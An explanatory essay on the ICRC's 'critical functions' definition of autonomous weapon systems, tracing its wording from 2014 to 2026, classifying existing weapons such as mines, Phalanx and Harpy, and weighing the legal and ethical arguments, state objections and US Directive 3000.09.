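# The ICRC's critical functions approach to autonomy in weapon systems

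## What the ICRC counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. It calls selecting and attacking targets the "critical functions" of a weapon. A weapon that can take off, steer and return to base by itself is not autonomous under this definition if people control both critical functions.

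The ICRC is a humanitarian organisation with its seat in Geneva. Through the Geneva Conventions of 1949 states gave it a mandate to protect and assist people caught up in armed conflict. It also promotes and helps to develop international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how parties fight wars and protects people who are not, or no longer, fighting. Three IHL rules on attacks matter here:

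- Distinction: parties may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and not at civilian objects or at civilians who take no direct part in the fighting.
- Proportionality: parties may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive against the concrete military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: those who plan or decide on an attack must take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians, and must call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

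States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Its parties decide by consensus. The talks began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has continued them since 2017 under the heading "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS).

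### The wording from 2014 to 2026

The ICRC first raised the subject in 2011, when it called on states, in a report on the challenges facing IHL, to consider the legal, ethical and societal issues before developing or deploying autonomous weapons. In March 2014 it brought 21 states and 13 independent experts, including roboticists, lawyers and ethicists, to Geneva for a three-day meeting. There was no internationally agreed definition, so the ICRC (2014) defined autonomous weapon systems for the meeting as weapons that can "independently select and attack targets", with autonomy in the critical functions of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. To contrast this with other kinds of autonomy, one speaker noted that autopilots had flown military and civilian aircraft for many years, whereas people kept direct control of target selection and attack in the vast majority of weapons.

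That first wording was somewhat ambiguous. A radar that acquires and tracks aircraft while an officer decides whether to fire performs two of the four listed functions, and it is unclear from the list alone whether the weapon is then half autonomous or not autonomous at all. "Independently" is also an imprecise word for a machine that follows its programming.

The ICRC had tightened the definition by the time of its second expert meeting, which brought 20 states and 14 individual experts to Versoix, near Geneva, in March 2016. This meeting had a narrower purpose. Participants went through weapons already in service, type by type, to learn how people keep control of them and what that might imply for future ones. The report of the meeting, the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention,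 and spells out both verbs. To select is to "search for or detect, identify, track, select". To attack is to "use force against, neutralize, damage or destroy". (The wording itself dates from an ICRC report of October 2015.)

Acquiring and tracking became parts of selecting, which reduced the critical functions from four to two. To qualify, a weapon had to perform both without a human. "Without human intervention" replaced "independently", so the definition now depended on what people do rather than on how intelligent or independent the machine is. The explanation of "attack" covers damage to objects as well as harm to people, which is wider than the CCW's term "lethal" suggests. One participant at Versoix remarked that weapons that shoot only at missiles and rockets would not count as lethal.

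The definition covers weapons that some states call "highly automated" as well as those they call "fully autonomous", and the ICRC told the meeting that it was not proposing to prohibit all of them. In a paper for the CCW the following month, the ICRC (2016) explained that a broad definition would let states examine existing weapons, see what makes some of them acceptable, and apply those findings to new ones. Several participants thought the definition was too broad a basis for regulation, and this objection has persisted.

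In 2019 the ICRC kept the sentence and added an explanation of how such a weapon works. According to the ICRC's *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflicts*, the weapon's most important feature is that it "self-initiates, or triggers, an attack" in response to its surroundings and on the basis of a generalised target profile. To varying degrees, the user will not know the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. This addition is probably more important than any change of verb, because it explains why the absence of a human should make a difference.

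The ICRC also changed the verbs in its definition, writing in its May 2021 position paper that autonomous weapon systems "select and apply force to targets without human intervention" (ICRC, 2021). This replaced the legal term "attack" with a phrase that covers only the physical event. IHL defines an "attack" as an act of violence against the adversary, and the duties that go with attacking fall on people. Saying that a weapon attacks can suggest that it has taken over the legal act as well as the physical one.

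The ICRC adopted the phrase "select and engage" in March 2024, when it sketched possible treaty language in its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*. The phrase was already common. The US Department of Defense had used it in a 2012 directive, as had Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, in a 2013 report that the ICRC excerpts in its online casebook. The change brought the ICRC closer to vocabulary that states already knew, without changing which weapons it had in mind. The submission was more careful than earlier texts about human involvement. It covers a weapon designed to work "without the need for human intervention after activation", so a weapon that a person could override still counts. It also discounts human inputs that do not materially affect the selection or engagement of targets, so a weapon still counts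 if its operator presses a button that makes no difference to what it hits.

The fullest current statement of the ICRC's definition is *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, published in October 2025. It keeps "select and engage", explains "engage" as "apply force", and includes the sensor trigger and the target profile in the meaning of "without human intervention". In March 2026 the ICRC released a new version with an executive summary and editorial changes, but the substance of the definition stayed the same.

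### From activation to strike

To see what "without human intervention" means, suppose an officer launches a munition to search ten kilometres of road for enemy armoured vehicles.

Before the launch, engineers build and test the munition, and somebody gives it a target profile. This is the generalised pattern that will trigger a strike, such as a shape, a heat or radar signature, or a speed and direction of travel. The munition can detect only measurable features that tanks usually have, not "an enemy tank" as such. The ICRC calls these features a "generalized proxy for a target".

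The next step is activation, which the ICRC defines as the point at which the system no longer requires human intervention to select and engage targets. The munition reaches this point at launch, a gun on a ship's deck when the crew switches it to automatic mode, and a mine when soldiers put it in place. At activation the officer can know what the profile contains, which stretch of road the munition will search, how long it can stay in the air, and what reconnaissance has shown about the traffic. The officer does not know which vehicle the munition will strike, or whether it will find one.

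Lawyers disagree about whether an attack with such a weapon begins at activation or only when a particular object triggers the strike. The ICRC argues for activation. By definition no human intervenes afterwards, so activation is the last moment at which a person can make the assessments that IHL requires. The ICRC finds support in the CCW's amended protocol on mines, under which several rules that usually govern attacks apply from the time soldiers lay the mine. On this view, the officer must judge in advance whether every strike the munition might carry out, over the whole road and for the whole flight, would be lawful.

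Once the munition is in the air, its sensors take readings. The ICRC lists heat, light, movement, shape, velocity, weight, and acoustic or electromagnetic signals among the things sensors may measure. Meanwhile, the officer's information about the road gets older. A column of tanks may have left it, or civilian lorries may have turned on to it, and the officer will not find out unless somebody is watching.

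The software then compares the readings with the profile. A strike requires only a match, so what the weapon does can differ from what the officer intended. A tractor matches if it gives off the right heat and has roughly the right outline. A tank may not match if its crew has hidden it under insulating cloth. Such errors also happen with mature systems. A speaker at the 2016 meeting said that Iron Dome, the Israeli rocket-defence system, had a success rate of almost 90 per cent and had in some cases misidentified friendly aircraft as threats.

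A match triggers the strike. The officer does not choose the vehicle or the exact time and place, and may learn them only afterwards. How much this lack of knowledge matters varies greatly between weapons. Another speaker in 2016 described the American C-RAM, a gun system that protects military bases against rockets and mortar shells. Its operators enter the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, and the system uses these to work out the zones in which it may fire. A commander decides when to switch it on and can switch it off again. The commander does not know which shell the gun will hit next, but knows fairly well what kind of target it will be and where. The officer in the road example knows less, but both have activated an autonomous weapon system in the ICRC's sense.

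The ICRC classifies a weapon as autonomous even if a person can switch it off. It says that almost all autonomous weapons in use today have a supervisor who can step in. A weapon that fires unless a person stops it can strike without any human act, whereas one that must wait for a person's approval requires human intervention in the application of force.

### Which weapons are in and which are out

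In its 2021 paper, the ICRC reduced its definition of an autonomous weapon to whether a person chooses the specific target to strike. Most weapons are easy to classify this way, though the classification of a few depends on how their users set them.

A remotely piloted drone that flies on autopilot does not count as an autonomous weapon, because a crew on the ground watches the video, picks the target and releases the weapon. The autopilot only holds the course and altitude. Drones of this type could become autonomous weapons without any visible change. Many remote-controlled systems can already identify and track targets, and the ICRC estimates that a software upgrade, or merely a change of doctrine, would be enough to let them apply force autonomously too.

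A missile locked on to a ship chosen by a person also doesn't count, even if it steers itself for the whole flight and corrects its course as the ship turns. The ICRC expressly excludes navigation and "locking on" to pre-defined targets. A missile does count if the crew fires it towards a patch of sea and leaves its radar to find a ship there. The 2016 report describes missiles that work this way, and also the Mark 48, a heavyweight torpedo that an operator can guide by wire or leave to find its target with its own sensors. Whether the torpedo counts therefore depends on how it is used. For such cases, the 2025 paper refers to weapons that "have modes that function in this manner".

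The ICRC counts close-in weapon systems, the rapid-fire guns that defend ships against incoming missiles, as autonomous weapons. Examples are the American Phalanx and the Dutch Goalkeeper. A radar detects an approaching projectile, a computer estimates its path, and the gun fires. A sailor usually supervises but does not choose which missile the gun shoots at. Short-range defensive weapons of this kind have been in service since the 1980s, and at least 30 states had them by 2016. At the 2016 meeting, some participants doubted whether such fast systems leave enough time for anyone to intervene. The reply was that C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar) systems operate only for limited periods. That is reassuring about the overall risk, but it does not show that a person has time to intervene while the system is operating.

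The ICRC counts active protection systems, which do a similar job for tanks, as autonomous weapons for the same reason. Israel's Trophy uses radar to detect incoming rockets and rocket-propelled grenades, and fires a burst of small metal balls at any that its computer calculates will hit the vehicle. Crews normally leave Trophy on for a whole journey, and nobody on board chooses which rockets or grenades it fires at.

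The ICRC now counts mines as autonomous weapons, the inclusion that most surprises newcomers. A pressure mine has one crude sensor and a target profile that consists of little more than a weight. Soldiers activate it when they lay it, and anything heavy enough can then set it off. They do not know who or what will do so, or when. In 2021 the ICRC noted only that mines "have also been described as crude AWS" (autonomous weapon systems), but since 2024 it has listed them among the weapons that fit its definition. Some sea mines are more discriminating. The American CAPTOR, now retired, was tethered to the seabed, compared the sounds of passing vessels with stored submarine signatures, and released a torpedo when it found a match.

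The ICRC's definition also covers sensor-fused munitions. An artillery crew fires a shell such as the Swedish-French BONUS or the German SMArt 155 at an area where it expects armoured vehicles, and the shell uses its sensors to find and attack one. Even if the gunners are confident that every vehicle in the area is a tank, they have not chosen which one the shell will attack. The US directive differs from the ICRC's approach in classing some weapons of this sort as "semi-autonomous", on the grounds that a human operator has selected the target group.

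A loitering munition flies over an area until it finds something to hit. Whether the ICRC counts it as an autonomous weapon depends on whether the munition or a person selects the target. Israel's Harpy counts because it searches for radars whose emissions match its stored signatures and dives on them. The related Harop can also work this way, but it doesn't count on missions where an operator controls it remotely and picks the target. A speaker in 2016 described the small Hero 30 as keeping a human in charge of both selection and attack.

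The best-known report of an autonomous weapon in combat is hard to classify. *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, a commentary by the British advocacy group Article 36, quotes a UN panel of experts on fighting in Libya in March 2020. According to the panel, weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating forces, and their users had programmed them to attack without a data link to the operator. The lack of a link does little to settle whether they meet the ICRC's definition, since a missile locked on to a ship chosen by its operator needs no link either. The panel's phrase "fire, forget and find" implies that the munition searched for its own target, which would meet the definition. But "remotely engaged" suggests the opposite, and the quoted passage does not establish which strikes, if any, took place in the autonomous mode.

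To count as an autonomous weapon, a system must perform both critical functions without a human. Sentry guns on borders and around bases can pick out a person with their sensors and keep aim. But to the ICRC's knowledge in 2021, a remote operator still had to authorise each use of force, so these guns did not count as autonomous weapons. However, manufacturers had already offered versions that need no authorisation.

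The ICRC does not count decision support systems, the software that helps people choose targets, as autonomous weapons, whether or not they use artificial intelligence. Such a program may search drone footage and suggest targets, but a person decides what to do with the suggestions, and the program itself applies no force. The exclusion applies only while a person makes that decision. The ICRC's 2021 paper includes, among possible future autonomous weapons, networks in which target-selection software directly triggers a separate weapon, so that the two together select and engage targets.

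The ICRC's definition does not depend on how sophisticated a weapon is, and an autonomous weapon may or may not use artificial intelligence. The ICRC says it based the definition on the role of humans rather than on a specific technology so that new rules would stay relevant as technology changes. An aircraft that an AI flies through an entire mission, dodging missiles and planning its own route, is therefore not an autonomous weapon system so long as its crew picks each target and orders each shot. A buried mine with a pressure plate is an autonomous weapon even though it contains no computer.

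## Why selecting and attacking, and not navigation

The ICRC classes a buried mine as an autonomous weapon, but not an aircraft flown by AI, because of what the user knows about the strike. The aircraft's crew has picked a target and can judge whether attacking it is lawful, but the soldiers who laid the mine cannot make that judgment because they do not know what will set it off. The ICRC argues that this difference matters under existing law and would matter ethically even if every strike were lawful. In a June advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) described the common root of both concerns, writing that autonomous weapons "reduce a user's ability to control the use of force".

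### The legal argument

IHL binds people, not machines, and States and armed groups can act only through human beings. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the main rules on attacks, addresses some of its precautions expressly to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Software can measure and compare, but the ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and answer for that determination. In the ICRC's report of the 2016 meeting, Richard Moyes of Article 36 gave the example of a machine that fires at heat patterns common to armoured vehicles. Such a machine is carrying out a process whose results a commander has tried to anticipate, rather than applying a legal rule.

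The next premise is that the rules on attacks require judgement about a particular context. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A civilian vehicle that an army borrows to take soldiers to the front meets this test only while it is used that way. It is harder still to judge whether a person may be attacked. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who acts for personal gain remains protected from attack, but one who means to help the enemy loses that protection while participating in hostilities. A sensor might register the same movements in both cases. Proportionality also depends on context, because the expected civilian harm varies with who is near the target at that moment, and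 the value of destroying the target varies with how the battle is going.

The third premise is that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the target, the time or the place. A gunner aiming at a tank at a crossroads can look at both before deciding whether to fire. An officer who sends a munition to search ten kilometres of road cannot judge each strike this way, because at launch there is no particular vehicle to assess.

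This is why the ICRC wants the officer to judge every possible strike at activation. The officer must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes, so the judgement is practicable only if there are few possible outcomes. Launching the munition would be an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles on the road could reasonably be expected to trigger it, or if the officer does not know what else might. Taken literally, a duty to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" are lawful would rule out every weapon that ever makes a mistake. The ICRC seems to intend a less strict duty, since it also writes of a user who is "reasonably satisfied" that the attack will not be indiscriminate.

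An assessment made at activation is useful only if it still holds when the weapon strikes. The ICRC therefore says that users may direct autonomous weapons only at types of target whose legal status will probably stay stable until the strike. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature, so their status changes relatively little. They are also easier to tell apart from civilian objects. According to the ICRC, a weapon set to detect the signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one set to strike utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

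A soldier's status can change within seconds if they are wounded or decide to surrender. The signs of surrender are also ambiguous. Some states, including France and Belgium, treat a white flag as surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, treat it as a wish to negotiate. The status of objects is not fully stable either, because destroying a tank must offer a definite military advantage at the time of the strike.

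### When an attack begins

In the ICRC's view, each time a weapon selects and engages a person or object is a separate attack, and each attack begins when the weapon is activated. An officer who launches a munition able to strike three vehicles therefore begins up to three attacks at once, some of which may never lead to a strike.

This is awkward, but counting strikes separately prevents the user from approving a long operation on its overall balance when some of its strikes are unlawful. Moyes warned in 2016 that autonomy could broaden the idea of "an attack" in this way, from a local action to something closer to a campaign. The ICRC does allow some aggregation. If a force sends loitering munitions against several radars as part of one assault on an air-defence system, it may judge the military advantage of each strike in light of the whole assault.

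Others have a reason to choose a later moment, because the legal definition of an attack requires an act of violence, and a munition that circles for an hour and finds nothing has not committed one. The 2016 meeting left the matter open. One speaker said that each use of force must comply with IHL, but that for pre-planned attacks people make the legal assessments at the planning stage.

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) argues that the user cannot complete the required legal assessments at activation, regardless of when the attack begins. The duty to verify a target concerns the particular person or object that force will hit. A user may know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object a sensor has just detected is a rocket launcher or a lorry. According to Sari, the duty therefore cannot be fulfilled until the weapon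 has identified an actual target. The proportionality assessment must also wait, because an attacker has to verify the target first.

If this is right, either a supervising person or the weapon must complete verification after activation. Sari breaks verification into four elements (gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target legally and identifying the individual target) and examines how operators and machines might divide them. Such a division is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's position that people may never hand legal assessments to a machine.

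The ICRC says that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own, and that after activation the user must still do everything feasible to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. But a user who has judged all possible strikes has not verified the actual one, and Sari's objection on this point is strong. It weakens the ICRC's account of how people can use autonomous weapons lawfully more than its choice of critical functions, because the gap in verification exists only because the weapon, and not a person, selects the individual target.

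### The ethical argument

The ethical premises come from a meeting with independent experts in August 2017. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) discusses whether computer-controlled processes may replace human decisions to use force, even when the result is lawful. It focuses on objections that better technology would not remove.

One reason to focus on selecting and attacking is the loss of human agency. A person who activates an autonomous weapon intends something general, such as to destroy any armoured vehicle of a certain type within a certain area over the next hour, but nobody intends to destroy a particular vehicle at a particular time and place. The ICRC says the link between the user's intention and the weapon's action must be direct, but does not specify how direct.

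Moral responsibility weakens for the same reason. A state can hold the commander legally accountable, but the ICRC also asks what justified killing these particular soldiers in these circumstances. The soldiers' match with a technical signature explains why the weapon struck them but does not justify their deaths. A person aiming a weapon may spare an enemy soldier whom the law permits them to kill, while an autonomous weapon strikes whenever it detects a match.

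The argument from dignity is that it matters how people are killed, not only whether they are. Christof Heyns, whom the ICRC quotes, said that people targeted by autonomous weapons become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". The argument applies even to combatants who are lawful targets.

The ICRC connects these concerns to law through the Martens Clause, which first appeared in the Hague Conventions of 1899. The clause says that the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect civilians and combatants in cases no treaty covers. Lawyers disagree about whether this is a binding test for weapons or only an ethical guideline.

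Evidence about the public conscience is also fairly limited. In a 2017 Ipsos poll of 11,500 people in 25 countries, 56 per cent opposed autonomous weapons and 24 per cent supported them, but opposition was only 31 per cent in India and 36 per cent in China. A 2011 survey is more informative because it distinguished autonomy from remote control. In that survey, 81 per cent of respondents rejected autonomous weapons, compared with 53 per cent for remote-controlled drones. The ICRC cautions that public opinion is not the same as public conscience.

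These concerns are strongest when the weapon targets people, because an object such as an incoming rocket has no dignity and is owed no justification. This is part of the ICRC's case for its proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. But the ethical objection to killing an infantryman after a signature match applies equally to killing a tank crew that way. The ICRC acknowledged in 2018 that weapons aimed at objects also kill people inside or near them, and that ethical concerns might limit those weapons too. The legal argument from stable status is therefore a much better basis than the argument from dignity for treating tanks differently from soldiers.

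The main ethical argument for autonomous weapons is that they might be more precise than weapons under direct human control, and so kill fewer civilians. The ICRC answered that there was no evidence for this, and that any such benefit would depend on the context, whereas the loss of dignity would not. Better evidence could overturn the first point, and the second will not persuade someone who thinks that the number of civilian deaths matters most.

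### Where navigation fits

Modern weapons automate many functions, including flight control, communications and fault checks. Sari explains that the ICRC introduced the idea of critical functions to single out the automation that raises legal or ethical concerns. The category is fairly small. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute study that found 154 weapon systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting, of which 49 met the ICRC's definition.

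The legal argument supports leaving navigation out. A cruise missile may fly far and take a long time to arrive, but its user has chosen a specific target and time for the strike, and so can assess the strike before launch even if the missile steers itself. The ethical argument also supports leaving navigation out, because choosing a route is not normally a decision to use force against anyone.

A speaker at the 2016 meeting described a case that tests this reasoning. Engineers program a ground robot to attack a certain object under strict limits, but give it complete freedom over how it reaches the object. The robot drives through a village and causes civilian damage. The speaker concluded that programmers would have to limit the robot's movement as well as its targeting.

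The example shows that autonomous navigation can harm civilians even when a weapon attacks only what it should. IHL covers such harm because it requires parties to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, not just attacks. But the ICRC's argument concerns a different problem. The robot did not select the villagers as targets, and its freedom to choose a route does not prevent the user from judging in advance whether the object is a lawful target, though the user must also consider the journey. If a person has chosen that specific object, the robot falls outside the ICRC's definition, and rules based only on that definition would not address the danger to the village.

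In its paper for the CCW, the ICRC (2016) listed greater mobility among the developments that could make autonomous weapons less predictable, since a mobile weapon encounters more varied surroundings over longer periods. It said that a stationary weapon performing one task for a limited time in simple surroundings may be acceptably predictable to its user, while one that roams a wide area and attacks different types of target may not be. In 2019 the ICRC noted that the vast majority of existing autonomous weapons were not mobile.

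These positions are compatible. Autonomous navigation is not enough to create the ICRC's concern, but it can make the concern much worse when the weapon also selects and attacks targets by itself. A simple calculation with invented figures shows how. Suppose that a weapon strikes whenever its sensors find a match, and that it has enough ammunition to do so each time. Then:

expected wrong strikes = objects encountered that are not lawful targets × false-match rate

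A weapon's false-match rate is the share of the non-targets it encounters that it mistakes for targets. Suppose a fixed gun protects a base for ten minutes, while a mobile munition searches 50 square kilometres of new ground an hour for six hours. If there are eight civilian vehicles in each square kilometre, the munition encounters 50 × 8 × 6 = 2,400 vehicles.

| Invented figures | Fixed gun | Mobile munition |
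|---|---|---|
| Time active | 10 minutes | 6 hours |
| Objects encountered that are not lawful targets | 5 | 2,400 |
| False-match rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected wrong strikes | 0.005 | 2.4 |

On average, the gun makes one wrong strike in every 200 activations and the munition makes more than two per flight, even though their software is equally accurate. To match the gun, the munition would need a false-match rate of about 1 in 480,000. Cutting its flight to ten minutes would reduce the expected number of wrong strikes to about 0.07. In practice the comparison is probably worse for the munition, because its false-match rate may rise as it moves into surroundings its designers did not test it in.

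Suppose a drone flies the same six-hour route on autopilot, with the same software, but a crew must choose each target. The software still produces 2.4 false matches on average, but none of them triggers a strike by itself. The crew may also make mistakes, but someone has looked at a particular vehicle and decided whether to attack it.

The calculation also shows that the number of encounters matters more than whether the weapon steers itself. A munition that follows a fixed search pattern encounters as many vehicles as one that plans its own route, although the second weapon's user knows less about where it will be. A mine does not move, but it can encounter thousands of people if it stays active for years. Autonomous navigation is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the problem the ICRC describes.

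### Whether human control at activation is enough

Some argue that people exercise enough control over an autonomous weapon by designing it, testing it, deciding where to use it and switching it on. In 2016 the ICRC divided a weapon's life into development, deployment and operation, and asked whether human control in the first two stages could make up for little or none in the last.

At the 2016 meeting, Lieutenant Colonel Alan Schuller of the US Naval War College agreed that the decision to kill belongs to humans, but argued that they need not make it close to the moment of the strike. In his view, if a person gives a machine a narrowly defined target and the machine finds and attacks it precisely, the person selected the target. His main concern was whether people can reasonably predict that the weapon will comply with IHL. He thought that weapons that "select and engage" targets deserve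 careful attention, but that the phrase does not identify which weapons are legally objectionable.

The ICRC responded to this type of argument in 2018. In its view, people must do more than build, field and switch on a weapon; the effects of the attack must also connect directly to the person's reasons for activating the weapon in that particular situation. Designers cannot supply this connection because they do not know the circumstances, and commanders can supply it only to the extent that they can foresee what the weapon will do.

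Like Schuller, the ICRC treats activation as the decisive moment for legal assessment. It also accepts that people can use some autonomous weapons lawfully under tight constraints. The two differ on how often prediction will be good enough for lawful use. Schuller would apply a standard of reasonableness to each combination of technologies. The ICRC doubted in 2019 that users could comply with IHL "in all but the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments", and it wants states to agree on limits in advance.

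The ICRC also wants a person to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off, but this only partly solves the problem. The supervisor needs to understand the situation, have time to react and have a working link to the weapon. People also tend to trust automated systems too much. If the weapon is very fast, the supervisor may not be able to intervene until after it has made its first mistake.

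The ethical disagreement is deeper, because better prediction does not settle it. The ICRC says that a weapon could be highly predictable and reliable in attacking enemy soldiers and still raise concerns about agency and dignity. Someone who accepts Schuller's test would find little to object to in such a weapon, but the ICRC would still be concerned that nobody had decided to kill those particular people.

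## Objections to where the line falls

Several states think the ICRC's line covers weapons they already use lawfully, while some scholars think it misses the stage at which people are actually losing control of targeting. Both disputes are harder to settle because there is no agreement on what a weapon does when it "selects" a target.

### Mines and missile defences

The objection that the ICRC's definition is too broad rests on long experience with older weapons. The Phalanx gun entered service in 1980, and Sari notes that armed forces have so far used such guns mostly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Mines have their own treaty rules, which the United States described to the GGE in 2025 as a sound legal framework. If one definition covers these guns, mines and a drone that uses machine learning to hunt for vehicles, a state may fairly ask what they have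 in common that needs a new treaty.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions gives the objection some support. Hayir's 2022 article, *Defining Weapon Systems with Autonomy*, cites it as an example of defining a weapon by listing exceptions. The convention exempts munitions that meet five conditions, one of which is that each submunition can detect and engage a single target object. A sensor that finds its own target therefore helps exempt a weapon from the treaty, because the weapon scatters fewer explosives blindly, while under the ICRC's approach the same sensor can make the weapon autonomous.

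Sari also thinks that mines do not belong in the category. A mine reacts to whoever disturbs it, without comparing anything or applying real criteria, whereas a Harpy searches for radars and checks what it finds. This describes the two machines fairly, but the ICRC's legal argument concerns the user, and soldiers who lay a mine know even less about what it will strike than the crew that launches a Harpy. Including mines is therefore consistent with the ICRC's reasons, even if it stretches the ordinary meaning of "select".

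### Automated and autonomous

Many states would narrow the definition by separating automated weapons from autonomous ones. By their definitions, an automated weapon responds in set ways in environments its designers foresaw, while an autonomous weapon can determine its response in circumstances it was not programmed for. Italy used the distinction in 2018 to exclude existing weapons that follow prescriptive rules and behave entirely predictably. The objection is serious because the ICRC's own legal case depends on whether users can foresee what their weapons will do.

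British military doctrine defined autonomy much more narrowly in 2017. According to Hayir, it required a system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which would exclude every existing weapon on the ICRC's list. In 2023, Britain joined the United States and five other states in proposing draft articles with wording much closer to the ICRC's. The articles covered weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further input from an operator.

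Hayir reports that the Chinese military's definition narrows the category to "AI weapons", which use artificial intelligence to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. This excludes pressure mines and older guns that work without AI, however little the user knows about what they will hit.

The ICRC replies that there is no clear technical line between automated and autonomous systems, and the evidence supports this. Hayir found that some writers call an anti-vehicle mine "automatic", while others call it "automated" and put self-driving cars in the same class. The chair of the 2014 CCW meeting reported that there was no generally accepted place to draw the line. Estonia and Finland added in 2018 that automated systems can also be unpredictable.

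Russia was also sceptical of the ICRC's concept. It told the GGE in 2018 that attempts to set universal parameters for the "so-called 'critical functions'" could hardly give practical results, and that states should rely on their own standards. It mainly questioned how anyone would measure a "significant" level of human control over those functions. That difficulty is real, but it affects the rules a treaty would impose more than which weapons they should cover.

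The ICRC has the stronger argument about the definition. Even when a weapon follows simple rules, as a mine does, its user may not know what it will strike. Complexity still matters, because a system trained by machine learning may fail for reasons that neither its designers nor its users can reconstruct. That is a good reason to place stricter limits on such systems, but not to treat simpler weapons as a separate subject.

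### The homing munition and the American categories

The most developed national scheme is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it keeps the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon system. Like the ICRC's, that definition depends on whether the weapon can select and engage targets by itself after activation. It includes, as a subcategory, weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

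American policy therefore classes guns like Phalanx as autonomous, as the ICRC does, but accounts for their lower risk with an exemption. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if they strike only materiel. The directive does not cover mines. American practice thus supports the objection to including mines, but not the objection to including missile defences.

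The directive also has a "semi-autonomous" category for weapons intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It includes homing munitions that lock on after launch, if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

A munition that searches an area for a class of vehicle tests where this category ends. Accounts of the American scheme in 2014 called such a munition semi-autonomous, on the reasoning that a person had chosen the class. The 2023 text points the other way. It says that a particular formation of tanks is a specific target group but a particular model of tank is not. The officer who sends a munition along ten kilometres of road could use it in three ways:

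| What the officer chooses | ICRC | Directive 3000.09 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| One tank, on which the munition homes | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| One column of tanks, from which the munition takes any | Autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| Any tank on the road | Autonomous | Autonomous |

The two schemes now differ only on the column of tanks. The American position is reasonable, since an officer who has watched the column can judge that every vehicle in it is a lawful target. But the officer cannot predict which tank the munition will hit, and this matters if one of the tanks is passing a bus full of civilians.

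The American category also depends on tactics, which inspecting the weapon doesn't reveal. If the crew fires the same munition from further away, or lets its seeker scan more ground, other vehicles may come into view. Sari observes that as users widen the search in this way, a homing munition gradually moves into genuine target selection.

The Pentagon's categories may change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) gave the deadline as 90 days. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary a week later to ask how the department would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the scope for human judgement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating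 the definitions rather than replacing them.

### From working definition to treaty scope

In 2016 the ICRC used the definition only to study which limits work in existing weapons, so it could answer the complaint about breadth by saying that inclusion did not mean prohibition. Hayir supports this by pointing out that the 1997 mine ban covers only anti-personnel mines, yet nobody concludes that an anti-vehicle mine is not a mine. Excluding current weapons would also discard evidence about how they fail, such as when a Phalanx on an American warship misidentified its target and fired on friendly forces.

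The ICRC has since used the definition to set the scope of the treaty rules it wants, so it now matters more whether a weapon falls within it. The earlier reply still largely holds for missile defences. The ICRC would regulate them, but their users already limit them to a narrow range of targets and short periods, under human supervision.

The ICRC can say that a weapon covered by its definition is not necessarily banned, but this reply holds less well for mines. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and anti-personnel mines do that. A state that never joined the 1997 ban on these mines could end up accepting a ban by joining the new treaty, unless that treaty left mines to the existing agreements. A government deciding whether to sign will want to know what the definition commits it to, and that depends on the rules attached to the definition.

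### What it means to select

Britain told the GGE in 2018 that Phalanx can detect a target using parameters its controller has specified, but cannot both detect and select one by its own reasoning. The ICRC says that Phalanx selects. They agree about what the gun does and differ over the verb, which has at least four possible meanings:

- **Detecting an object.** Almost any weapon with a seeker does this, including a missile homing on a ship that its crew picked out.
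- **Matching an object to a profile that people have set.** Phalanx and the Harpy do this, and so, very crudely, does a pressure mine. The missile sent after one chosen ship drops out.
- **Choosing among candidates.** The mine drops out too, and a Harpy selects only when it finds more than one suitable radar.
- **Deciding what may lawfully be attacked.** No weapon in service does this, so the definition would cover nothing that exists.

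The ICRC uses "select" to refer to profile matching, though its vocabulary has shifted. Its 2015 formula treated identifying a target as part of selecting it. In 2025, Sari reports, the ICRC proposed listing identification as a separate function, in which a system scans its surroundings and matches what it finds against a profile. The machine does the same thing in both versions, but "select" covers less in the second.

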